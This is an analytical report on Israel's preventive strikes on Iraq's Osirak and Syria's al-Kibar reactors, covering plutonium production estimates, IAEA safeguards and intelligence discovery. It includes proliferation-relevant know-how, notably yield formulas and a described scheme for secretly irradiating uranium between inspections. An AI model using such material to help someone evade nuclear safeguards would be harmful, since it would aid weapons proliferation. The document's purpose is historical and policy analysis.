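# Israel's preventive strikes on Iraq's Osirak reactor (1981) and Syria's al-Kibar reactor (2007)

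## Reactors, plutonium and Israel's undeclared weapons

Israel has twice sent aircraft to destroy a nuclear reactor in a hostile Arab state. On 7 June 1981 its F-16 fighters, escorted by F-15s, bombed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad. On 6 September 2007 Israeli jets destroyed a building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in the eastern Syrian province of Deir ez-Zor, where Bashar al-Assad's government had almost completed a reactor with North Korean help. Neither reactor had started up. *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann's survey of attacks on nuclear facilities, reports that the 1981 raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin publicly defended that raid soon afterwards, but Israel did not admit to the Syrian one until March 2018.

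The strikes on Osirak and al-Kibar were preventive, meaning that they were meant to stop a threat that might arise later, when no enemy attack was imminent. Israel wanted to keep Iraq and Syria from getting nuclear weapons, and it made this aim a declared policy towards hostile states in the region, known as the Begin doctrine. Israel has nuclear weapons itself by nearly every outside estimate, though it will not confirm this. Iraq and Syria had given up the right to build such weapons by joining the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which Israel had not joined. Judging how much of a threat either reactor posed first requires some physics, because a reactor is only one part of a weapons programme and produces plutonium slowly.

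### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear explosive needs several kilograms of a material whose atoms split when neutrons hit them and release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Weapon builders use two such materials, highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own, and 0.7% uranium-235, which can. A state can enrich uranium without a reactor, by raising the share of uranium-235, preferably above 90%. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so the plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in mass, usually by spinning uranium gas in hundreds or thousands of linked centrifuges. The physicist John Holdren calculates in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that one kilogram of uranium enriched to 93% uranium-235 takes about 232 kilograms of natural uranium.

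The plutonium route uses uranium-238. Inside a running reactor, uranium-235 atoms release neutrons as they split, and some uranium-238 atoms absorb these neutrons and become unstable uranium-239. In two steps, over hours and days, uranium-239 decays into plutonium-239, which can sustain a chain reaction as uranium-235 does. A reactor that uses graphite or heavy water to slow its neutrons can run on natural uranium, so its owner does not need an enrichment plant. Al-Kibar was a graphite reactor of this type. Osirak, a French research reactor, was designed for enriched fuel and would have made plutonium differently.

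Plutonium must be separated from reactor fuel before it can be used in a bomb. Syria's reactor was modelled on the small graphite reactor at Yongbyon in North Korea. Lightly irradiated fuel from Yongbyon held about 0.27 to 0.30 kilograms of plutonium per tonne of uranium, according to Albright's *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994). Nearly all the rest was unchanged uranium, along with fission products, the fragments of split atoms. These fragments are highly radioactive, so workers move the spent rods by remote control to a cooling pond and leave them there until the most intense radioactivity has died down. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Introduction to Reactors and Fuel Cycle* (2014), trucks then take the Yongbyon rods to a separate chemical plant. There, operators dissolve the fuel, extract and purify the plutonium, and turn it into metal.

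This last stage is called reprocessing. Plutonium and uranium are different elements, so ordinary chemistry can separate them, but the work must be done behind heavy shielding. Holdren considers reprocessing more demanding, more dangerous and harder to hide than enrichment. A state with a reactor but no reprocessing plant has no bomb material, so analysts of Iraq and Syria looked for a reprocessing plant in each country.

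### How much plutonium a reactor makes

For a reactor that runs on natural uranium, Albright gives a simple formula:

**kilograms of plutonium a year = P × C × 365 × 0.9 ÷ 1,000**

P is the reactor's thermal power, or heat output, in megawatts. C is the capacity factor, in effect the share of the year for which it runs at full power. Multiplying P, C and 365 gives the year's heat in megawatt-days. Each megawatt-day leaves about 0.9 grams of plutonium in the fuel, and dividing by 1,000 converts grams to kilograms. Splitting roughly one gram of uranium produces a megawatt-day of heat, so the reactor makes a little less than one plutonium atom for every atom it splits.

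Yongbyon's reactor had a thermal power of about 25 megawatts. If it ran 80% of the time, which Albright thought was close to its limit, it would produce 7,300 megawatt-days of heat a year and so about 6.6 kilograms of plutonium. At 60%, near the historical average for commercial reactors of the same family, it would produce about 4.9 kilograms. North Korea preferred to call it a "5 megawatt" reactor, which was its electrical output, and using that figure instead of the thermal power would understate the plutonium by a factor of five.

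Albright allows an error of up to 10% in the formula's 0.9, and the figure applies only when the operator removes the fuel early, while the plutonium is still weapons-grade. Fuel that stays in longer builds up heavier plutonium isotopes, which weapon designers do not want, and more of its plutonium splits inside the reactor, which lowers annual output. Albright estimates that a much larger North Korean reactor, of about 700 megawatts, would produce 140 to 180 kilograms of plutonium a year if run for weapons, and 90 to 120 if run for electricity. The formula also does not work for a reactor with highly enriched fuel, which contains little uranium-238 to convert into plutonium.

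The usual measure for such amounts is the "significant quantity" used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear facilities. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines it as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A 25-megawatt reactor running 80% of the time would need about 15 months to make 8 kilograms of plutonium, and one of about 30 megawatts would need a year.

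Eight kilograms of plutonium, the "significant quantity" used in accounting and inspections, is a cautious figure. It allows for processing losses, and a finished weapon can contain much less. The Institute for Science and International Security assumed 2 to 5 kilograms per weapon for North Korea. Richard Garwin and Georges Charpak put the amount at about 6 kilograms in a passage from their 2002 book, quoted in Milan's *Arithmetic of power and plutonium*. A reactor can therefore produce less than one significant quantity a year and still yield roughly enough for a bomb, which is how Albright described Yongbyon.

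### Why attackers strike before the fuel goes in

Fresh natural uranium is only weakly radioactive. The dangerous fission products build up once the reactor runs, and from then on a bomb may scatter them. Graphite reactors with metal fuel are especially hazardous because, as Albright notes, the fuel can catch fire by itself in air under some conditions, and a fire can release a significant fraction of the radioactive material. Even a near miss on a working plant causes alarm. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that a drone had damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates in May, and that the station had needed diesel generators for backup. An unfuelled reactor carries none of this risk, so an attacker who cares about civilians or the reaction abroad has good reason to strike before the fuel is loaded.

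The other reason is that operators can remove plutonium from a reactor before it is bombed. North Korea shut down the Yongbyon reactor for about 70 days in 1989. Albright estimated that its operators could have unloaded at least half the core in that time, or 25 to 50 tonnes of fuel containing 7 to 14 kilograms of plutonium. Three years later, inspectors found that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted, but they could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms. In 1994 the operators emptied the core so fast that inspectors could no longer reconstruct its history. Bombing the reactor at that point would have stopped new production but would not have destroyed any plutonium North Korea had already removed.

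So the first loading of fuel acts as a deadline for the attacker, before the reactor has made any plutonium and perhaps before anyone has built a reprocessing plant. A government that waits for firm proof of a weapons programme may miss the chance to strike at lower risk. If it strikes in time, it has to rely on its judgement of what the owner intends to do.

### What the treaty asked of Iraq and Syria

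The NPT was supposed to make such guesses unnecessary. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and, under Article III, accepts IAEA safeguards, the accounting and inspections the agency uses to check that nuclear material is not going into weapons. The member declares its material and facilities, and inspectors compare the records with what they find, take samples, and fit seals and cameras. They aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity before the state could make a bomb from it. How quickly they must do this depends on the glossary's "conversion times", which are seven to ten days from plutonium metal to finished bomb parts and one to three months from irradiated fuel. Both figures assume that the state has already built every plant it needs and has the rest of the weapon ready.

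Iraq had been a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since it came into force in 1970, and Osirak was under safeguards. Inspections in Iraq began in May 1973, at an older Soviet-built reactor. After the raid, the IAEA's director general told the UN Security Council that the inspections, the latest in January 1981, had found no breach. The council's *Resolution 487* (1981) recorded the agency's testimony that safeguards on all of Iraq's nuclear activities had been "satisfactorily applied to date".

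Iraq's clean record in 1981 was good evidence that it had diverted nothing so far, but much weaker evidence about what it would do with a working reactor ten years later. Safeguards allow a treaty member to own a reactor and even to make plutonium, provided it declares the material and keeps it in peaceful use. Safeguards can also fail. One example of misuse in the IAEA's glossary, which matters a good deal for Osirak, is an operator putting undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor, irradiating it and removing it. A member may also leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that its supreme interests are in danger, as North Korea announced it would in March 1993.

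Syria's case is simpler, because Syria hid the reactor. According to the glossary, a state must send the IAEA preliminary information on a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. Syria sent nothing. After the bombing, it said that the building had been a conventional military one and so lay outside its safeguards agreement. The agency replied that the agreement had no exemption for military sites, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile of the site, *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*. The IAEA's board found Syria in breach in 2011. After Assad fell in 2024, the new government let inspectors in. In September 2026 the agency reported that Assad's government had failed to declare the reactor, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The IAEA's director general, Rafael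 Grossi, still did not say what Assad had wanted the reactor for, because intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*).

### Israel's own position

None of these duties applied to Israel, which has not joined the treaty. Israel has a narrower kind of safeguards agreement with the IAEA, as do India and Pakistan, Nuclear Engineering International notes in a report on the agency's work in 2024. This kind of agreement covers only the material and facilities that it lists, and Israel's does not list the reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert. Israel could therefore make plutonium there without declaring it and without violating the NPT, while the same conduct in Iraq or Syria would have been a violation.

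Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, a practice known as nuclear opacity, so outsiders have to estimate its stockpile. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, put it at around 90 warheads in January 2026, probably unchanged from a year before. They infer such figures from what they can learn of a country's forces and of the plutonium and enriched uranium it has probably produced, so the estimate is much less certain than it looks. They believe that Israel is modernising its Jericho ballistic missiles, and they report that it stepped up construction at a new site at Dimona in 2025. Israel has not disclosed the site's purpose, but because the old reactor dates from the early 1960s, they think the site could be for a replacement to make plutonium.

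### Preventive and preemptive

The two raids were preventive strikes, though people often call them preemptive. A preemptive attacker expects the enemy to attack within hours or days and tries to strike first, whereas a preventive attacker fears what the enemy may be able to do in some years' time. Even specialists confuse the terms. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center commissioned Fuhrmann's study of "preventive war" and then introduced it to readers as a history of "preemptive" strikes.

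The time needed to produce plutonium shows why "preventive" is the right word. If Israel had not attacked and Syria had started its reactor the next day, the reactor would have needed about 15 months to make one significant quantity of plutonium, even if it had performed as well as Yongbyon at its best. The fuel would then have had to cool. Albright reckoned that North Korea, which had a large reprocessing plant, would need at least three and a half months to process a full core, and Syria still had to obtain a plant. Fuhrmann judges that neither Iraq nor Syria was on the verge of building a weapon when Israel attacked. Begin also defended the 1981 raid by citing a future threat, saying that if Israel had stood by, Saddam Hussein would have produced "three, four, five bombs".

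Iran bombed Osirak before Israel did. In September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, Iranian Phantom jets hit the reactor and did minor damage. Iran was already at war, so it did not have to consider whether an Iraqi attack was imminent. Israel had to argue in 1981 that a reactor with no fuel in it was sufficient reason for a strike.

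## What the Osirak reactor could have produced

In the early 1980s, experts' estimates of how much plutonium Iraq could have produced with Osirak ran from about 1 kilogram a year to more than 20. The experts disagreed mainly because they assumed different things about where Iraq would put its uranium and how much it could do before inspectors or the French noticed.

### The reactor and the laboratories beside it

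Around the end of 1974, Iraq began negotiating with France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, according to the political scientist Dan Reiter in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). Iraq also asked for a reprocessing plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). France supplied neither, but agreed in 1975 to supply a copy of Osiris, its research reactor at Saclay, where engineers tested how fuels and materials stood up to an intense flow of neutrons. The French called the copy Osirak and the Iraqis called it Tammuz-1. Next to it stood Tammuz-2, a very low-powered reactor with a similar core, used for measurements and training.

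Osiris could run at 70 megawatts, and some accounts give the same figure for Osirak. The IAEA put Osirak's power at 40 megawatts and explained that the reactor could not run at higher power in the local climate without substantial modifications. The core was to sit at the bottom of an open tank, under about ten metres of water, inside a rectangular channel that the agency's staff called the "chimney". Its grid had 56 positions for fuel, control elements and samples, all visible from above through the water.

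The fuel was uranium enriched to 93% uranium-235. In June 1980 France delivered 39 fuel elements for the two reactors, containing about 12.5 kilograms of uranium, and sent no more before the raid.

Italy supplied laboratories for the same site. CIA analysts reported in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) that Iraq signed contracts for a radiochemistry laboratory in April 1976 and for four more facilities, including one to make reactor fuel, in February 1978. These laboratories worried outsiders because they could have given Iraq small-scale practice in shaping uranium into fuel for a reactor and chemically handling material irradiated in it.

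Iraq gave civilian reasons for all this. A group of experts appointed by the UN secretary-general after the raid wrote *Armed Israeli Aggression Against the Iraqi Nuclear Installations and Its Grave Consequences* (1983), relying partly on information from Iraq. They wrote that Iraq's older Soviet-built reactor produced too few neutrons for some research, and that Iraq wanted to test fuel and train engineers for a nuclear power station it hoped to buy. An Osiris-type reactor suits both purposes.

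### Seizing the enriched fuel

The quickest way Iraq could have made a bomb was to recover the uranium from the fuel elements and shape it into a weapon, without running the reactor. Robert Selden, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, confirmed that such uranium could be used directly in nuclear weapons at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearings published as *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981). CIA analysts had already judged in *Iraq's Nuclear Interests, Programs, and Options*, a memorandum from about 1979, that Iraq might build a bomb from French fuel as early as 1981, though 1983 or 1984 was more likely.

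That forecast assumed that France would send a full first load of fuel for each of the two reactors. The CIA later put each load at about 12 kilograms, which would have given Iraq about 24. France sent only about half of that, 12.5 kilograms. This fuel contained about 11.6 kilograms of uranium-235, less than half of the IAEA's significant quantity of 25. In *Safeguards and Tamuz* (1981), Hans Gruemm, who ran the agency's safeguards department, therefore ruled out a bomb from this fuel.

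Gruemm's conclusion is slightly too reassuring. The significant quantity is a conservative threshold, and the Soviet-built reactor nearby used about 15 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 80%. That fuel contained up to 12 kilograms of uranium-235, which could have brought Iraq's total to almost 24 kilograms. But Iraq would have had to remove the fuel from both reactors and process some that was already radioactive.

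France had also taken a precaution without telling Iraq. In July 1980, a French official told American diplomats in Paris that France was irradiating the fuel before shipping it, according to a US cable described in *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (Daragahi, 2021). The official said this made the uranium unusable for weapons, but the added radioactivity is better seen as an obstacle that would cause delay. Gruemm himself put "nearly unirradiated" fuel in the same class as fresh fuel when he discussed how fast a state could make a bomb. Because Iraq did not know about the precaution, France could not cite it publicly to reassure anyone.

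Iraq could hardly have hidden a seizure of the reactor's fuel. Inspectors could count the fuel elements from above, and irradiated fuel under water gives off a blue glow, Cherenkov radiation, that dummies would lack. Taking enough fuel for a weapon would also have stopped the reactor. Israel therefore had to fear an open seizure, in which Iraq would break its commitments and try to finish a bomb before anyone could respond.

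### Making plutonium around the core

The other fear was that Iraq would use the reactor to turn natural uranium into plutonium. The rule of thumb for natural-uranium reactors, which would give about 10.5 kilograms of plutonium a year for a 40-megawatt reactor running 80% of the time, does not apply to Osirak because the whole fuel delivery contained only about 0.9 kilograms of uranium-238. Iraq would have had to add natural uranium, and its output would have depended on how much it could place within reach of the neutrons. Fewer neutrons would also have been available because Osirak used ordinary water, which absorbs more of them than graphite or heavy water does.

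In a December 1981 paper reprinted in the United Nations study, IAEA staff worked out what secret plutonium production would involve if Iraq kept the added uranium inside the chimney. Iraq would first need uranium that inspectors were not tracking, made into elements about a metre long and weighing up to 20 kilograms. After an inspector left, operators would rearrange some 35 fuel elements and insert about 20 natural-uranium elements among them. Before the next visit, they would remove the natural-uranium elements, by then intensely radioactive, move them to a hiding place in heavy shielded flasks, and put the fuel back as it had been. With monthly inspections, they would do this twelve times a year. Collecting 8 kilograms of plutonium would take about 500 natural-uranium elements and more than 1,000 movements in and out of the pool. The operators would also have to falsify the operating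 records, and Iraq would then have to extract the plutonium chemically.

The IAEA's staff calculated that Iraq could make up to about 2 kilograms of plutonium a year this way at full power, and less once the shuffling cut into operating time. Iraq would also have used up a great deal of French weapons-grade uranium to make a much smaller amount of plutonium. Running at 40 megawatts for a year, the reactor would have produced 14,600 megawatt-days of heat. At roughly a gram of uranium-235 per megawatt-day, it would have split more uranium-235 than France had delivered in total.

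Iraq could have made more plutonium by surrounding the chimney with a "blanket" of natural uranium to catch neutrons escaping from the core. Gruemm thought the best arrangement, with natural uranium both inside and outside the chimney, could yield one or two significant quantities a year, or 8 to 16 kilograms. But Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven National Laboratory told the senators that a blanket would probably produce as much as a tenth of the core's heat, which at Osirak means about 4 megawatts. Iraq would have needed extra cooling equipment to remove that heat, and a visitor would very likely have noticed it.

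Israelis also claimed there was a secret bunker under the reactor, but Daragahi reports that US officials found no evidence of it. Gruemm believed that a similar claim about a hidden laboratory referred to the vault for the control-rod drives, which was shielded from the core by thick concrete and steel. A separate underground channel, built for neutron experiments, could have held some uranium, but he expected it to yield much less plutonium than a blanket.

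### The competing estimates

Roger Richter gave the senators the highest figure, 17 to 24 kilograms a year. Richter, an American, had inspected reactors for the IAEA, though never in Iraq, and had resigned three days before he testified. The table compares his estimate with others and shows how long it would take to make 8 kilograms at each rate. Where a row lists no arrangement, Reiter does not specify one.

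| Estimate by | Where the natural uranium goes | Plutonium a year | Time to 8 kg | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | Vacant core positions | about 1 kg | 8 years | *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | Not given | about 2 kg | 4 years | Reiter |
| IAEA staff, 1981 | Inside the chimney | up to 2 kg | at least 4 years | United Nations |
| France | Not given | about 4 kg | 2 years | Reiter |
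| Israel | Not given | about 8 kg | 1 year | Reiter |
| CIA, 1983 | Blanket around the core | up to 10 kg | about 10 months | *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* |
| Gruemm, 1981 | Core and blanket | 8–16 kg | 6–12 months | Gruemm |
| Richter, 1981 | Core or blanket | 17–24 kg | 4–6 months | Senate Foreign Relations Committee |

These times cover only the irradiation. Kouts thought that making the plutonium for one device would take about a year, that getting it into a useful form might take another, and that building the weapon would then take an unknown amount of time. According to Reiter, the Congressional Research Service estimated that Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead, even if it evaded every inspection.

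Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have produced differ mostly because analysts made different assumptions about where the uranium would be placed. Those who assumed it would stay inside the core estimated 1 or 2 kilograms, and those who assumed a uranium blanket around the core estimated 8 or more. The Israeli figure of 8 kilograms was therefore physically possible, but probably only with a blanket, and the CIA strongly believed that Iraq would find it very difficult to build one without the IAEA or the French detecting it.

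Richter's figure is harder to defend. He did not show a calculation, but the rule of thumb gives 17 to 23 kilograms of plutonium a year for a 70-megawatt natural-uranium reactor running 75% to 100% of the time. If he calculated his range this way, he assumed the wrong type of reactor and nearly twice the correct power. At 8 kilograms per bomb, the "three, four, five bombs" Begin warned of would have taken at least twelve years to produce at the IAEA's figure of 2 kilograms a year, and three to five years at Israel's figure of 8.

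### What stood in Iraq's way

The low estimates are reassuring only if someone would have noticed a blanket or 1,000 suspicious movements. Richter thought the inspectors would not have. They came to Iraq about three times a year and gave several weeks' notice, and since 1976 all of them had been Soviet or Hungarian, because a state could reject inspectors of other nationalities. There were no cameras, and inspectors had no right to enter the Italian laboratories until Iraq declared nuclear material there. Iraq also had about 90 tonnes of Portuguese yellowcake (uranium concentrate), which was not yet under full safeguards, and Richter believed Iraq could convert it into material for irradiation.

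Israel raised many of the same objections, and the IAEA's staff answered each of them. They had planned to use cameras that took a picture every few minutes and to carry out inspections at least monthly, rising to 26 a year if large amounts of fresh fuel arrived. Iraq had let inspectors see the yellowcake, and the Italian laboratories would come under safeguards as soon as nuclear material entered them. The agency had also proposed a French inspector and a Swiss inspector, and Iraq had accepted both.

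Richter and the IAEA were both largely right, because Richter was describing inspections as they stood in 1981 and the IAEA was describing what it planned to do once the reactor was running. Gruemm confirmed that two or three visits a year had been the rule while there was too little fuel for a bomb. The stricter arrangements were still a draft when Israel attacked, so nobody can know how well they would have worked. Richter conceded that inspectors could look for undeclared material inside the reactor, where Iraq would have had to put it.

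In its paper, the agency also acknowledges a limit on its inspections that helps Israel's case. In November 1980 the IAEA asked its specialists whether inspectors could detect the diversion of as little as 1 kilogram of plutonium a year. The specialists found this impractical and advised keeping the usual goal of 8 kilograms. Iraq could have made 1 or 2 kilograms a year without reaching that threshold. To detect such slow production, the agency would have relied on cameras and on inspectors noticing unusual activity around the pool.

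French technicians were a stronger barrier, since they worked at the site continuously and filed daily reports. But the contract required Iraq to allow their inspections only until 1989, according to Reiter, and France planned to hand over control after a period of operation. During Iraq's war with Iran, Israel also saw how quickly fighting could interrupt outside supervision. Days after the war began, Iraqi troops moved into the site, and in October 1980 the State Department asked Paris whether French officials were still there and had access to the fuel. Iraq then postponed an IAEA inspection on safety grounds. Some French technicians stayed, however, and in January 1981 inspectors working at night under blackout rules accounted for all the fuel.

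France's best control was the fuel, which Iraq could not make itself. France meant to allow only one load at the reactor at a time. The IAEA's staff thought that making plutonium inside the chimney would use up three or four complete loads a year. The CIA estimated that running constantly at full power would take about six loads, compared with three or four in normal use. France would have seen the extra orders and could have stopped deliveries.

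Israel had reason to doubt that France would be so firm. Iraq sold France oil and bought French weapons, and it had already won one argument over fuel. In the late 1970s France developed "caramel", a fuel enriched to only about 7%, and tried to substitute it for the weapons-grade uranium it had promised. Iraq refused, caramel was not yet commercially available, and France delivered the 93% fuel. France insisted on caramel only after the raid, when the two governments were discussing a replacement reactor. Reiter thinks France might have insisted on it even without the raid, because François Mitterrand, who became president in May 1981, favoured tighter controls on nuclear exports.

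Caramel fuel would have ended the danger of Iraq seizing fuel for a bomb, since uranium enriched to 7% cannot make one. It would have done less to stop Iraq from producing plutonium. Five scientists warned that Iraq could still do so by adding a layer of natural uranium, according to JTA's *Scientists Warn Against Selling Even Low Grade Nuclear Fuel to Iraq*, and the CIA agreed that this would remain possible. Reiter writes that caramel is less suited to plutonium production, but this is doubtful because about 93% of its uranium is uranium-238, which produces plutonium in a reactor. The fuel itself would therefore have produced some plutonium, although in fuel elements that France had supplied and inspectors could count.

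### Reiter's case and the best reply to it

Reiter argues that Osirak would not have given Iraq a bomb even if Israel had not attacked it. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, inspectors or technicians would probably have detected any attempt to do so, and France would then have cut off the fuel. He adds that the reactor had mechanical problems. Mahdi Obeidi, a senior Iraqi nuclear scientist, recalled flaws in the aluminium pipes leading to it that would have cost about $25 million to repair.

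Jeremy Tamsett had defended the raid a year earlier in the same journal, *Nonproliferation Review*, partly on the ground that Osirak could have made 25 kilograms of plutonium a year. Reiter answers this easily, since the figure is higher than even Richter's. The Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman, whom Gruemm quotes, made a better argument. He accepted that safeguards worked well as long as a state respected them, but objected that Iraq could leave the NPT on three months' notice. Every barrier in Reiter's argument depended on Iraq's continuing consent or France's resolve, while the reactor and the skills gained from running it would have stayed in Iraq. Gruemm acknowledged that detection deters only if punishment follows, and he asked whether the Security Council could be relied on to impose it.

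How much Iraq could have gained by leaving the treaty depends on what was on site when it left. With one load of fuel and no prospect of another, it could have made roughly half a kilogram of plutonium inside the chimney, by the IAEA's figures, or less than 2 kilograms with a blanket, by the CIA's. Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, likewise wrote that the limited fuel would have defeated the attempt even if Iraq had thrown out the French and the inspectors. Ne'eman's objection is stronger when applied to the enriched uranium. If France had kept sending 93% fuel and let it accumulate, Iraq might eventually have held enough for a weapon without making any plutonium. The danger in the later 1980s would therefore have depended on French decisions about caramel fuel and the size of each shipment, which Israel could not control.

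### What Iraq intended

None of this settles what Iraq wanted the reactor for. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon", despite its declared purpose. Iraq's original request for a graphite reactor and a reprocessing plant also suggests that it wanted a weapon, as does the estimate of 2 kilograms a year, which shows that Iraqis had worked out by late 1979 how much plutonium Osirak could make. Obeidi saw "a mismatch between idea and reality" in the plan to get bomb material from the reactor.

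Iraqi scientists disagree about whether Iraq had a weapons programme before the 1981 strike. Khidhir Hamza, who later defected, claimed that Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a bomb in defiance of the NPT. But former colleagues and inspectors have accused Hamza of exaggerating his own role, and in 2003 he conceded that "it was difficult to cheat using that reactor". Khadduri told the Institute for Public Accuracy that he had worked on the nuclear programme before 1981 and was certain it would not serve military purposes. He later worked on the weapons programme that followed. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used several new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* and concluded that Iraq had no covert weapons programme until Israel attacked.

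Saddam may well have wanted a bomb before anyone had organised the work of building one. In about 1979, American analysts had no hard evidence that Iraq had decided to acquire nuclear weapons, but they believed it had at least decided to put itself in a position to do so. They expected Iraq to proceed slowly and in secret, and to seize the French fuel or misuse the safeguarded reactors only as a last resort, since an open violation could end foreign nuclear help and might bring an Israeli attack.

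## How al-Kibar was discovered and later confirmed as a reactor

Syria declared nothing at al-Kibar, whereas France and the IAEA knew Osirak's location, core layout and the exact amount of fuel on site. Construction at al-Kibar began in 2001, but neither Israel nor the United States could identify the building as a reactor until spring 2007, and the IAEA did not fully confirm it until September 2026.

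### A plain building near the Euphrates

American intelligence agencies had hints for years, unnamed officials told reporters on 24 April 2008 (*Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor*, 2008). In 2001 the agencies learned of contacts between North Korean nuclear organisations and senior Syrians. Analysts reviewed older material and concluded that the contacts had probably begun in about 1997, under Assad's father. By 2003 the agencies thought the contacts were probably nuclear, but they did not know what the two countries were building or where. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project somewhere around Deir ez-Zor. They searched satellite images of the region and found a large building in a canyon near the river, but its exterior was already complete and they could not tell what it was for.

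Syria had made the building hard to identify as a reactor from above. Analysts expect a reactor to have a heavy electricity supply, large ventilation equipment and a cooling system. Al-Kibar would have drawn its cooling water from the Euphrates through pipes leading to an underground tank, and its electrical equipment was also buried. After finishing the reactor hall, the builders added thin outer walls and a light roof, which hid an outline much like that of the Yongbyon reactor building. An earth bank blocked the view from the canyon floor.

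Few Syrians knew about the project either. Assad entrusted it to Brigadier General Mohammed Suleiman, who worked outside the regular defence establishment, according to a book by the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman cited in Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026). Suleiman thought Israel could intercept Syria's electronic communications, so he had motorcycle couriers carry sensitive messages on paper in wax-sealed envelopes. A former director at Syria's military research centre said that staff sent to the site learned nothing beyond their own specialities. These precautions must have left foreign eavesdroppers with little to intercept.

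Amos Yadlin, who ran Israeli military intelligence in 2006, said in August 2026 that Israel's knowledge of the subject that year had been "5 or 6 out of 100". In early March 2007, according to the journalist David Makovsky, Mossad agents broke into the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, head of the Syrian Atomic Energy Commission, while he was at an IAEA board meeting. They copied the contents of his computer in less than an hour. On 8 March the head of Mossad took the material, including photographs from inside the al-Kibar building, to Prime Minister Ehud Olmert.

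In another Israeli account, which Al Majalla also summarises, agents planted spyware on a Syrian official's laptop in a London hotel in July 2007. Both operations may have happened, but July is too late for the original discovery because the Americans had conclusive photographs by the spring. Yadlin confirmed only "an operation with a Syrian scientist", and the American officials would not tell reporters who had obtained the pictures.

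### What the photographs showed

Dozens of photographs had been taken on the ground at different stages of construction. American analysts first had to establish that the photographs showed the building at al-Kibar. The analysts matched windows, doors and holes in the walls in the photographs with satellite images. In one case they followed a ventilation duct from an interior room out through a window and found it in the right place on a satellite image.

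Some of the interior photographs showed a steel liner for a concrete reactor vessel, wrapped in small pipes for cooling water. Others showed the top of the vessel, where vertical tubes for control rods and fuel were arranged much as they are at Yongbyon. The IAEA later estimated from the pictures and other information that the core had 843 fuel channels. According to the American officials, only North Korea had built gas-cooled graphite reactors of this type in the previous 35 years. They also had a photograph of Othman in Syria with Chon Chibu, who ran the plant at Yongbyon that made reactor fuel.

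The officials also had evidence that senior staff from Yongbyon had visited repeatedly before construction began, and that North Korean nuclear officials were in the area of the reactor in 2007. A reporter objected that Syria might not have needed North Korean help, because the design went back to Calder Hall, a British reactor whose technology had long been public. That was possible in principle, but Syria had no experience building anything similar, and it is hard to see why the North Koreans were there if not to help.

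The IAEA estimated al-Kibar's thermal power at 25 megawatts or more. By the rule for natural-uranium reactors, a 25-megawatt reactor would produce the same amount of plutonium as Yongbyon, about 6.6 kilograms a year (just under one significant quantity) if it ran 80% of the time and 4.9 kilograms if it ran 60% of the time.

NTI says the reactor could produce enough plutonium for one or two weapons a year, but making two would require a design that used only about 3 kilograms per weapon. An 80% capacity factor is also optimistic for a country's first production reactor.

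Even 4.9 kilograms is more than twice the 2 kilograms that the IAEA's staff thought Iraq could make inside Osirak's chimney. To make that much, Iraq would have had to smuggle natural uranium in and out between inspections. Syria would have produced plutonium in the ordinary fuel just by running its reactor, and no inspectors would have come because it had not declared the site.

### Four conclusions and how sure the Americans were

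The officials told reporters that they had given President George W. Bush four conclusions about al-Kibar, each with its own level of confidence.

| Conclusion | Confidence when Israel struck | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Interior photographs matched to satellite images |
| Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear work | High | About a decade of contacts and visits |
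| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium, rising afterwards | Likeness to Yongbyon, a cargo shipment in 2006, North Korean officials in the area |
| The reactor was meant to supply a weapons programme | Low | No other plausible use |

Despite the "low" in the bottom row, the officials insisted that they believed the reactor was for weapons. They called their confidence low because they had reached this belief by ruling out other uses and had little direct evidence of a weapons programme. The site had no power lines or other equipment for supplying electricity, and Syria already had facilities better suited to research. The officials also considered whether North Korea might have wanted the plutonium for itself, but concluded that the reactor was for Syria and that North Korea's motive was cash.

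The officials had not found the rest of a weapons programme. There was no reprocessing plant in the area, and when a reporter pointed this out, one official agreed that the project "makes no sense without that". The officials offered no evidence of work on a warhead and could not say where Syria would get its uranium fuel. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), issued the same day, was firmer, saying there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not intended for peaceful purposes.

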